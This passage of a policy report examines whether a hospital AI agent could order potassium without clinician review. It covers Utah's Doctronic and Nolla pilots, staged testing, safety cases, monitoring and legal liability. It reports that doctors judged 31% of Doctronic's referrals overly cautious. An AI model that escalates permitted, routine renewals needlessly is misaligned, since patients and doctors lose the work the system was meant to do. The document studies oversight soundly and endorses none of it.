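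Doctronic, whose system renews about 190 common drugs, has a similar agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. A doctor first approves every renewal before it goes out, then reviews renewals soon afterward, and finally checks a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the middle phase, which would be a much weaker test.

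Seven months in, Doctronic was still in the phase where doctors approve everything. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either of two doctors counts as agreement, which is a generous way to count. Both figures would fall short of Legion's 98%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has begun an independent review.

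Before the launch, the company told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. That is four mismatches in 500, which gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on the mismatch rate. The pilot's lower figure doesn't contradict this result, because it comes from a different task with different reviewers. The gap shows why a hospital shouldn't accept a high score on one clinical task as evidence about another.

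The AI passed the other 28% of Doctronic's cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. An agent that escalated potassium cases at the same rate would refer 56 of the 200 patients to a doctor each day. One of Doctronic's founders says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might be right, but the earlier agreement figures would not apply to a less cautious system.

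After about three months of the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself used a published risk scale to rate the cases where its AI and the supervising doctors disagreed, and rated them as at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

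Neither AI may start a drug or change a dose, so the Utah renewals test only part of what potassium replacement needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a paper on the program, told Technology Networks in *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individualized doses. Potassium is one of them. A rule requiring 98% agreement would also work poorly for potassium, because clinicians endorsed the guideline's management in only 66.8% of evaluations in *Don't stop the heart*. No agent could agree with nearly all clinicians when they disagree that much with each other. A hospital would do better to count how many of the agent's orders fall outside an accepted range.

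Newer pilots give AI more to decide. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's system will prescribe certain acne drugs, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings, with outside evaluators overseeing the work (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)). University of Utah Health's chief innovation officer still spoke of having "a human in the loop". UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, does a task closer to potassium dosing. It gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that clinicians set (Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*). But those patients are at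 home and can measure their own glucose.

Hospitals mostly use agents for office work. In *Health systems scale AI agents* (Becker's Hospital Review), Intermountain describes agents that sort IT requests and reschedule appointments, while Mass General Brigham's digital chief says the system has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes collaborations on workflows such as referrals and insurers' prior approval, and none of these accounts describes an agent that orders potassium.

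### A staged path for potassium

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that a hospital should grant autonomy only step by step, as evidence accumulates. Prasad and colleagues proposed a similar approach for their potassium tool, starting with a silent trial and then having clinicians approve each recommendation. The path below adds a replay of old records, a randomized trial and a final stage without approval. Its numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own.

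| Stage | Begins when | What the hospital measures | Stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old records | The dosing rule is in writing and the agent's version is fixed | Dangerous orders and missed corrections in 30,000 past results | Any order is dangerous; the team fixes the cause and starts again with new cases |
| Silent mode, for three months | The replay is clean | The same, plus time to a proposed order and escalation rate | Any order is dangerous, or the agent misses more low results than doctors do |
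| Human-confirmed orders | Blind graders rate the agent at least as highly as the ward's doctors | Changes by clinicians, overcorrection, time to correction | A dangerous order reaches a patient |
| Randomized trial | 5,000 confirmed orders include no dangerous one | All four outcomes described below, plus staff time | An independent committee sees more harm in the agent's group |
| Delegated action for low-risk patients | The trial shows the agent is no worse than current care | The same outcomes, with a monthly sample of orders | Any order is dangerous, or someone changes the agent |

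The hospital should track four outcomes together. Missed corrections are low results with neither an order nor a recorded reason for waiting. Overcorrection is a level above 5.0 after treatment. Time to correction runs from the low result to the first normal one, and the escalation rate is the share of cases the agent passes to a doctor. Any one of these is easy to improve by making another worse. An agent could avoid overcorrection by giving tiny doses, but its patients would take longer to reach a normal level. It could avoid nearly all errors by escalating every patient, but then it would save no work.

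In the replay, the agent must see only what the record contained when the result arrived, because a later note might reveal what happened to the patient. A replay can test the agent's orders, but it can't show what the potassium would have been after a different dose, which was the main weakness of Prasad and colleagues' study. Grading is the most work, since 30,000 cases at a minute each would take 500 hours. Software could approve orders that clearly fall within the accepted range, and clinicians could grade the rest along with a random sample of the approved ones.

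Silent mode also exposes the agent to the problems of live data, such as late results and missing fields. The agent has to record its order as soon as the result arrives, because a doctor's order would otherwise appear in the record first and reveal the answer. Neither replay nor silent mode tests whether an order takes effect, so the hospital would have to test timeouts and duplicate orders separately, on a copy of its record system.

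If clinicians change few of the agent's orders before confirming them, that is weak evidence that the orders are good. Doctors in the simulation described earlier sent 35% to 45% of faulty message drafts unchanged. The hospital could ask a pharmacist to write orders for a random sample of patients without seeing the agent's drafts, and then compare the two sets.

A trial would also show more if it compared the agent with a rule engine supervised by a nurse, the tougher comparison suggested earlier, rather than with usual care. A comparison with usual care might only show that acting promptly on results is faster than waiting for a doctor.

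Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of patients overshoot under current care, and that the hospital would accept at most one percentage point more with the agent. For an 80% chance of showing this when the two are really equal, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an agent that is one point worse, each group needs about:

n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.64 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 5,900 patients

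Even then, if none of the 5,900 patients received a dangerous order, the upper bound on the rate of such orders would be about one in 2,000 patients. The trial would show whether patients do about as well on average, but the evidence that dangerous orders stay within the limit would still come mostly from the replay and silent mode.

The hospital could make the last step smaller by first letting the agent order repeat blood tests. Thongprayoon and colleagues include monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests among the low-risk tasks that an agent may do automatically. Ordering a missing test goes slightly further than identifying one, but an unnecessary test only means an extra needle stick for the patient. The Vanderbilt and Houston protocols both depend on repeat tests, and staff in Couture's study did only about half of the repeat tests on time.

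### A scope of practice and a safety case

Liu and Liu propose two documents for any agent that acts without case-by-case approval. An automation scope of practice records what the agent may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the hospital's own setting and lists the remaining risks.

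*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how to write the scope. The hospital divides the work into separate tasks and sorts them by clinical risk, ease of checking, urgency, and dependence on a doctor's knowledge of the patient. It then raises the level of review for any task where an error would be severe or irreversible. Treatment decisions with potentially irreversible harm stay with doctors. Intravenous potassium clearly belongs there. Tablets for a mild deficit might not, although the rubric doesn't settle the matter. An illustrative scope for them could look like this:

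| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Order potassium chloride by mouth, and a blood test for the next morning |
| Patients | Adults on two named wards, with a potassium of 3.0 to 3.4 and normal kidney function in the last 24 hours |
| Limits | 40 mEq per dose and 80 mEq a day, counting potassium from every source |
| Exclusions | Dialysis, heart failure, digoxin, spironolactone or similar drugs, crush injury, trouble swallowing |
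| If anything is missing or unclear | No order; alert the ward doctor, who has one hour to respond |
| Valid for | One version of the agent and one version of the dosing rule |

The heart failure patient with a potassium of 3.1 would not qualify. Heart disease makes both low and high potassium more dangerous, so a cautious hospital would probably leave such patients to a doctor at first. But people who take diuretics for heart failure are among those who need potassium most often, so excluding them would mean the agent saves much less labor.

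According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, a hospital that writes a safety case has to state assumptions it would otherwise leave unspoken. The example safety case below supports the claim that the agent may order oral potassium within the scope above.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No order exceeds the dose limits | Tests of the blocking software on every dose and daily total | Potassium that nobody entered in the record |
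| The agent treats only eligible patients | 30,000 clean replay cases, plus cases built around each exclusion | An injury or new drug that nobody has written down yet |
| Low results don't go untreated | A separate program that lists every low result with no order or reason after an hour | A recorded reason that is wrong |
| Patients do no worse than now | The randomized trial | Harms too rare for the trial to detect |
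| Staff can stop the agent and take over | Practice runs on the wards, including nights | Too few doctors on a busy night |

The claim about eligible patients is the weakest, because it depends on what the record contains. The bedside nurse could find out some of what the record leaves out by asking about new injuries and swallowing before giving the tablet. But the hospital can count on that check only if it tells nurses which facts the agent may lack, because a nurse may otherwise assume that someone has already checked.

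Supporting the last claim requires rehearsal as well as a written plan. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* recommends rehearsing hazards in simulation and then in the care setting, to test whether staff can follow the procedure. It also recommends that the hospital review every incident or near miss in the handover between AI and staff, and consider what it means for the safety case.

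A patient can also become unsuitable for treatment by the agent even if the agent hasn't changed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* therefore proposes that the safety case include conditions for reducing or ending the agent's authority over an individual patient. For example, if a patient's urine output drops on the third day, the agent should hand the patient back to a doctor without waiting for the next creatinine result to confirm that the kidneys are failing.

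### Retesting after changes

The health lawyer James Hennessy warns in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that an agent regulators approve in January might work quite differently by July. Patients change too, and the article's example is emergency departments before and after COVID-19. Strictly, 30,000 clean cases are evidence only about the version of the agent that produced them. A new model, a reworded instruction or a different laboratory unit could invalidate that evidence. A short correction that Chen and colleagues gave their agent about a diabetes test also changed which potassium tests the agent ordered.

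Rerunning the old cases would be cheap. Chen and colleagues' agent cost between 1 and 7 cents a task, so 30,000 cases would cost between $300 and $2,100, or more if the agent had to read long notes. Clinicians would only need to grade the orders that differ from the previous version's, because they have already judged the others. The hospital should also add new cases each time, because if developers keep correcting an agent until it passes the same 30,000, its score will become a less and less accurate measure of how it performs on new patients.

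Live evidence builds up much more slowly. If only 50 of the 200 daily patients were within scope, 30,000 live orders would take 600 days, and the vendor would probably replace the model long before then. Hospitals could pool their results if they used the same version of the model and similar rules. A hospital would also need a contract that stops the vendor from changing the model without notice.

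### Monitoring and taking authority back

Utah requires Doctronic to report each month how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or adverse outcomes the company learns of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A hospital could reserve the same right to stop using its own agent, but it would need to notice problems faster than monthly reports allow.

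Random sampling is slow to find rare errors. At 200 orders a day, an error that affects one order in 1,000 would occur about six times a month. If clinicians checked a random 10% of orders, they would miss all six in slightly more than half of months. Searching every order for warning signs, such as a potassium above 5.0 the next day, would work better for errors that show up in blood results.

If the hospital suspended the agent after any dangerous order, an agent that exactly met the limit of one in 10,000 would be suspended about every 50 days at this volume. Each time, the hospital would have to investigate and either restore the agent or explain why not. Few hospitals would accept a looser rule, because it would leave the agent running after it had placed an order that could have killed someone. The practical answer is probably to require an agent much safer than the limit.

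Near misses give an earlier warning because they are more common. Wu and colleagues recommend tracking how often safety checks stop an order and how often staff reverse one, along with response times and differences between patient groups. Suppose fixed limits normally block 30 potassium orders a month. A jump to 60 would be a clear sign of trouble even if no patient had come to harm. It might mean the model had changed, or the laboratory had started reporting creatinine in a different unit.

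Wu and colleagues want the system to reduce the agent's autonomy automatically when a threshold is crossed, without waiting for a committee. They would also grant autonomy separately for each task, each version of the treatment rule, and each unit, so a problem with potassium on the heart ward need not stop the agent from ordering repeat tests in orthopedics. Liu and Liu distinguish between withholding an action, downgrading the agent, and suspending it. For potassium, the hospital might withhold one order when creatinine is missing, require a person to confirm the agent's orders again after an update, and suspend the agent after a dangerous dose. The American Medical Association's framework, which Kallur summarizes, also makes continued authority depend on performance.

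An insulin pump that loses its sensor signal can return to the patient's programmed rate. A ward has no equivalent setting, so if the hospital suspends the agent at 6 a.m., someone has to deal with that morning's 200 low potassium results. Doctors may have stopped checking such results months earlier. A nurse-run protocol like Vanderbilt's would be a sensible fallback only if the hospital had kept its nurses trained to use it.

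## Who may allow it, and who answers for harm?

Even with all this evidence, a hospital would need legal permission to let an agent act alone. In the United States, an agent that orders potassium without clinician review would almost certainly count as a medical device, so its maker would normally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law also leaves prescribing to licensed practitioners, and software can't hold a license. Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its own rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions, but a state can't waive federal rules. If an agent's order harmed a patient, the hospital would probably be the easiest party to sue. The developer would lose its usual argument that a doctor made the final decision.

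### When software counts as a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and that can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps professionals make decisions about patients (clinical decision support) if it meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to an agent that only recommends a potassium dose (A1) and to one that orders the dose on its own (A3).

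| Condition | Recommends a dose (A1) | Orders alone (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring devices | Probably met, since a potassium result is a single reported value | Probably met |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Met | Met |
| It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations | Met | Not met, because it issues an order |
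| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, and isn't meant to rely mainly on the software | Met if it shows the results and the hospital's dosing rule | Not met, because nobody reviews anything |

An agent with no reviewer therefore fails the last two conditions, however accurate it is. Better explanations wouldn't qualify it for the exemption, which depends on a professional who can read them and disagree.

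The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave a professional one specific recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help an agent that suggests 40 mEq to a doctor, although there is often more than one appropriate response to a potassium level, as the differing advice for a level of 3.6 showed. The revision does not help an agent that acts alone, because the statute still requires a professional who can review the basis for the recommendation.

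The pharmacist could count as that professional if they saw the potassium result, the kidney function and the dosing rule, and the order had no effect until they agreed. But the pharmacist would then be authorizing each order, and the agent would be back at A2. A pharmacist who only checks for an excessive dose or a drug interaction isn't reviewing the decision to treat.

The agent's legal status can therefore depend on an EHR setting. The same model may fall outside the device rules while it can only suggest a dose, but become subject to them once it can create active orders. A hospital that built an agent for its own wards would be less sure of its legal position, since the FDA has mostly applied these rules to companies that distribute software to others.

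### Authorizing software that keeps changing

The FDA already authorizes devices that adjust treatment by themselves. For Control-IQ, the insulin system described earlier, it created a category of automated controllers with its own safety requirements, and later products can follow the same route. No such category seems to exist for potassium. The first maker of a potassium controller would probably have to ask the FDA to create one or go through full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

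The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices would be a useful starting point, even though a ward agent gets readings far less often than an insulin pump. In it, the FDA asks makers to plan for faulty or missing readings and for how the device will return to a safe fallback. A reviewer familiar with the guidance would probably object if the ward had no working fallback for when the agent stops.

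A language model also changes far more often than an insulin algorithm. Since 2022, federal law has let a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again if the device's intended use stays the same.

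For potassium, such a plan could easily cover a new dosing threshold or a correction to how the agent reads a laboratory's units. Replacing the underlying model is harder to cover, because nobody can describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. The maker could instead commit to releasing a new model only if it passed a specified test, such as the replay of old records described earlier. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept that for a drug that can stop the heart. If a hospital's agent ran on another company's model and that company changed it without notice, the plan would be useless.

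### Who may order a drug

Authorization as a device would not by itself give software the right to prescribe. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law", and the states decide who gets a license. Sara Gerke, the law professor who studied Utah's program, told Technology Networks that she reads the phrase to mean a licensed human.

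The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would change this by letting an AI system count as a practitioner if the state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. A 2023 version never came to a vote, and the current bill will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes before then. If it passed, a potassium agent would need permission from both the state and the FDA, so device authorization would matter more than it does now.

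A standing protocol might offer a way around the problem. A Vanderbilt nurse who gives 60 mEq for a potassium of 3.1 is carrying out a protocol that a doctor ordered for that patient, not prescribing in the ordinary sense. Federal conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients allow such protocols if they follow evidence-based guidelines, the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved them, and the hospital reviews them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly sign each resulting order in the record, but can do so after the patient has received the dose.

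How well this covers software depends on what the software decides. A rule engine that reads the dose from an approved table, after a doctor has put the patient on the protocol, only carries out decisions that doctors have already made. GRIP-II did something close to this, with a nurse still setting the pump. A language model that decides from the notes whether a patient has a crush injury is judging whether the protocol applies. Hospitals leave that judgment to nurses partly because a state board can take away a nurse's license.

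A cautious hospital could have a doctor confirm once, on admission, that the patient is eligible for the protocol, and let software handle each result after that. The doctor would not review individual doses, but a licensed person's decision would still be behind every order. That decision may no longer hold if the patient's condition changes, for example if their kidneys fail on the third day. The protocol would also settle only who is prescribing, and the software would still need to satisfy the FDA.

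### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic's prescription renewal system in Utah is the best test so far of how much a state can allow. Under the signed agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The state offers similar protection to a doctor who is named on a renewal but had no contact with the patient. The agreement does not waive any federal law, and patients keep every right to sue.

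The patient proves their identity, then photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions, and passes the case to a Utah doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It must pass the case to a doctor if it detects conflicting information, a possible complication or a case too complex for its guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

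Under the agreement, the first of the three review phases described earlier covers 250 patients, the second covers 1,000, and the third covers 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review instead reports that the first 250 applies to each class of drug. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so this could mean 2,250 reviews before the AI renewed every class on its own. That may help explain why doctors were still approving every renewal after seven months.

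The agreement set a term of 12 months from October 24, 2025, and allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still open to patients in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

The latest figures suggest that the AI completes a much smaller share of requests than its early results implied. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, obtained by reporters, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, or about a quarter. The 72% renewal rate from the first five months probably measures something different, since some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. But if the AI doesn't complete three-quarters of requests, the program saves doctors less work than the 72% suggests.

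When reviewing doctors didn't endorse a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI also passed some cases to a doctor because they required new laboratory work.

### The state's case, and the case against

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that critics compare the AI with an ideal doctor who reads the whole record. It says that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Patients also come to harm when they don't take their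 medication, and the memorandum cites an estimate that this causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It cites another estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

This is a fair argument about the baseline, and it also applies to potassium, since doctors and nurses miss doses and overshoot. But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It also states that recent records matter most for long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. The office still decided to encourage access to patients' records rather than require it, partly because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

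That last claim is hard to reconcile with the list. The version attached to the agreement includes furosemide, torsemide and spironolactone, which all affect potassium, and doctors routinely check potassium and kidney function in patients who take them. The memorandum proposes a blood test and a later electrolyte check for one diuretic, chlorthalidone, but doesn't explain why the others need less. The AI could therefore renew the heart failure patient's furosemide without seeing a potassium result. It couldn't renew the potassium chloride tablets that replace the potassium lost through furosemide, because the list includes magnesium salts but not potassium chloride.

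In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program, writing that it had learned of it only after it went live. The board argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that it would not suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about the later ones. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

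Gerke, with Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh of Emory University, raised a more basic objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, arguing that a state waiver doesn't make an unproven technology lawful under federal law. If Doctronic's system is a device, it would typically have needed FDA review even for a pilot, and it doesn't appear to have had one. The law on refills also seems to require a human prescriber. They doubt the expected benefit as well, because automatic renewal doesn't address other obstacles to taking medication, such as cost, side effects and complicated drug schedules.

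The named doctor on each renewal may be an attempt to meet the federal requirement. If so, it's a weak one, because a doctor who has seen neither the patient nor the request hasn't authorized the refill in any ordinary sense. A hospital that put the ward doctor's name on an agent's potassium orders would have the same problem.

The FDA could settle the matter but has chosen not to. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency told Politico the issue was outside its remit, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says the agency has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. A later administration could reverse that enforcement decision, so a hospital planning to spend years and a lot of money testing a potassium agent would be unwise to rely on it.

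Other states may also be less willing than Utah. About 40 have passed laws on how providers can use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action involving an AI chatbot. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls the action the first of its kind.

### Why renewing a drug is easier than acting on a result

When Doctronic renews a blood pressure drug, a licensed prescriber has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug and dose, and the patient has usually been taking it for months. The AI only has to decide whether anything has changed. An agent that reads a potassium of 3.1 has to decide whether the patient needs treatment, then choose a dose, a route and when to retest. Utah's ban on new drugs and changed doses would rule out nearly all of this work.

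The two systems also have different information. Doctronic can question the patient but often lacks recent blood tests, while a ward agent has the blood test but usually can't question the patient. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal, which a clinician would then look into. Similarly, a ward patient might tell the nurse that they vomited the last potassium tablet, but the agent will know only if the nurse writes it down.

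Some mistakes also cause harm faster than others. If the AI wrongly renews a statin, the pharmacist, the patient and the next doctor have weeks to notice, but a wrong potassium tablet takes effect within hours.

Nolla Health's acne pilot does let AI start treatment. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses among eight creams and gels, HealthDay reports. Two doctors review each prescription in advance, but only for the first 100 patients. To reach the next phase, Nolla's AI must agree with them at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that must go to a doctor under the rules, according to Holland & Knight. The second condition resembles the separate limit on dangerous errors that a potassium agent would need. But 100 patients without an error can't rule out an error rate of 3%. That may be good enough for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling.

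### The American Medical Association's four questions

The American Medical Association's nonbinding framework of October 2026 gives hospitals guidance while the law is unsettled, and a lawyer might well ask why a hospital hadn't followed it. Kallur lists the framework's four questions. The answers below apply to the narrow agent described earlier, which orders only potassium tablets for low-risk patients.

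| Question | An answer for potassium |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | It treats potassium levels of 3.0 to 3.4 in eligible adults on two wards |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | The replay, silent trial and randomized trial; failure can mean a fatal heart rhythm |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | Order tablets up to a fixed daily limit, and call a doctor if anything is missing |
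| Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | Unsettled |

Under the framework, hospitals should keep revisiting the second and third questions. On the fourth, they should assign responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This principle is sensible, and it tends to shift responsibility away from bedside staff. A ward doctor who can't change the agent's instructions, and doesn't see its orders until after the dose, has very little control over what it does.

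### Who would answer for a wrong dose

Suppose the agent orders 40 mEq for the dialysis patient because the dialysis appears only in a note, and the patient's heart stops. No American court seems to have decided a case like this, so the table below applies ordinary principles of negligence and product liability.

| Party | What it controlled | The claim against it | Its likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
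| Hospital | Whether the agent ran, for which patients, and within what limits | It gave the agent authority without enough testing or monitoring | It followed an approved protocol and watched the results |
| Ward doctor | The patient's overall care | The doctor should have excluded this patient | The doctor never saw the result or the order |
| Pharmacist and nurse | The last checks before the dose | They should have known the patient was on dialysis | They relied on the order, as the hospital had told them to |
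| Developer | The model, its updates and its warnings | The product was defective, or the warnings were inadequate | The hospital used it outside its instructions |

The hospital has the weakest position because it chose to remove the review and also answers for its employees' mistakes. Its safety case would matter a great deal in court and could help either side. It would show that the hospital had thought carefully about the risk, but also that the hospital knew the agent could miss facts recorded only in notes and went ahead anyway. A hospital without a safety case would probably be worse off.

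Evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes than doctors overall may not help much in court, because a jury would be deciding about one patient. Few doctors, for example, would knowingly order routine potassium for someone on dialysis. An agent that makes mistakes few doctors would make could lose more lawsuits than the doctors it replaced, even if it is better on average.

The developer has traditionally had two protections. First, American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes it harder to sue without proving negligence. Second, under the learned intermediary rule, makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. If no doctor makes that decision, the developer would find it much harder to shift the blame.

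Full premarket approval could restore some of that protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most devices reach the market by easier routes that give much less protection. Developers might therefore have a reason to seek full approval, though patients would then have fewer ways to recover damages from them.

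Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent fails to act. If it never acts on a potassium of 2.4, the patient's lawyer would have to show that someone had a duty to check the result. That duty clearly belonged to the ward doctor before the agent was introduced. A hospital that tells doctors they no longer need to check potassium takes on the duty itself, and it should say so in writing so that the doctors and the patient's family know who is responsible.

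A company can try to avoid liability through its terms of service, as Doctronic did in Utah's pilot. According to the state's *Policy Memorandum*, the terms said that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped any claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for almost everyone. The state proposed deleting the malpractice provision and lifting the cap for renewals, on the grounds that the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

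Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Doctronic's agreement with the state doesn't require insurance, but it does require the company to cover the state's losses from claims over the company's work. In that respect, the state protected itself better than patients. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility when patients are injured. A hospital buying a potassium agent could do better by specifying in its own contract who pays when patients are injured and how much insurance the developer carries.

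### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about treatment is a device even if a doctor makes the final choice. It falls into class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A potassium agent could well belong in class III. An independent body would have to assess it before sale in any of these classes, so letting the agent order potassium instead of only recommending it changes the regulatory requirements less in Europe than in the United States.

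European hospitals can build medical devices for their own use under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. They have to document the device's safety and can't pass it on to other institutions. A large hospital might develop its own AI agent for correcting potassium this way, but it would have no outside developer to share the blame for any harm.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. A medical device that contains AI and needs an independent assessment generally counts as high-risk, and its maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it.

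The Act's oversight rule doesn't clearly require a doctor to approve each order. It scales oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only when AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. The drafters evidently knew how to require case-by-case approval, but they didn't require it for medical devices. A hospital could therefore argue that live monitoring, an off switch and a doctor on call are enough for potassium tablets. A regulator could reply that nobody can override a dose the patient has already swallowed, so oversight of this agent has to come before the order. The regulator's argument seems stronger for infusions than for a single 40 mEq tablet dose in a patient with healthy kidneys.

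Nobody has to resolve this soon, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices, so those duties could be different by then.

European liability law is changing sooner. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The dialysis patient's family would therefore probably have an easier claim against the developer in Europe than in the United States. Claims against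 the hospital would still depend on each country's law.
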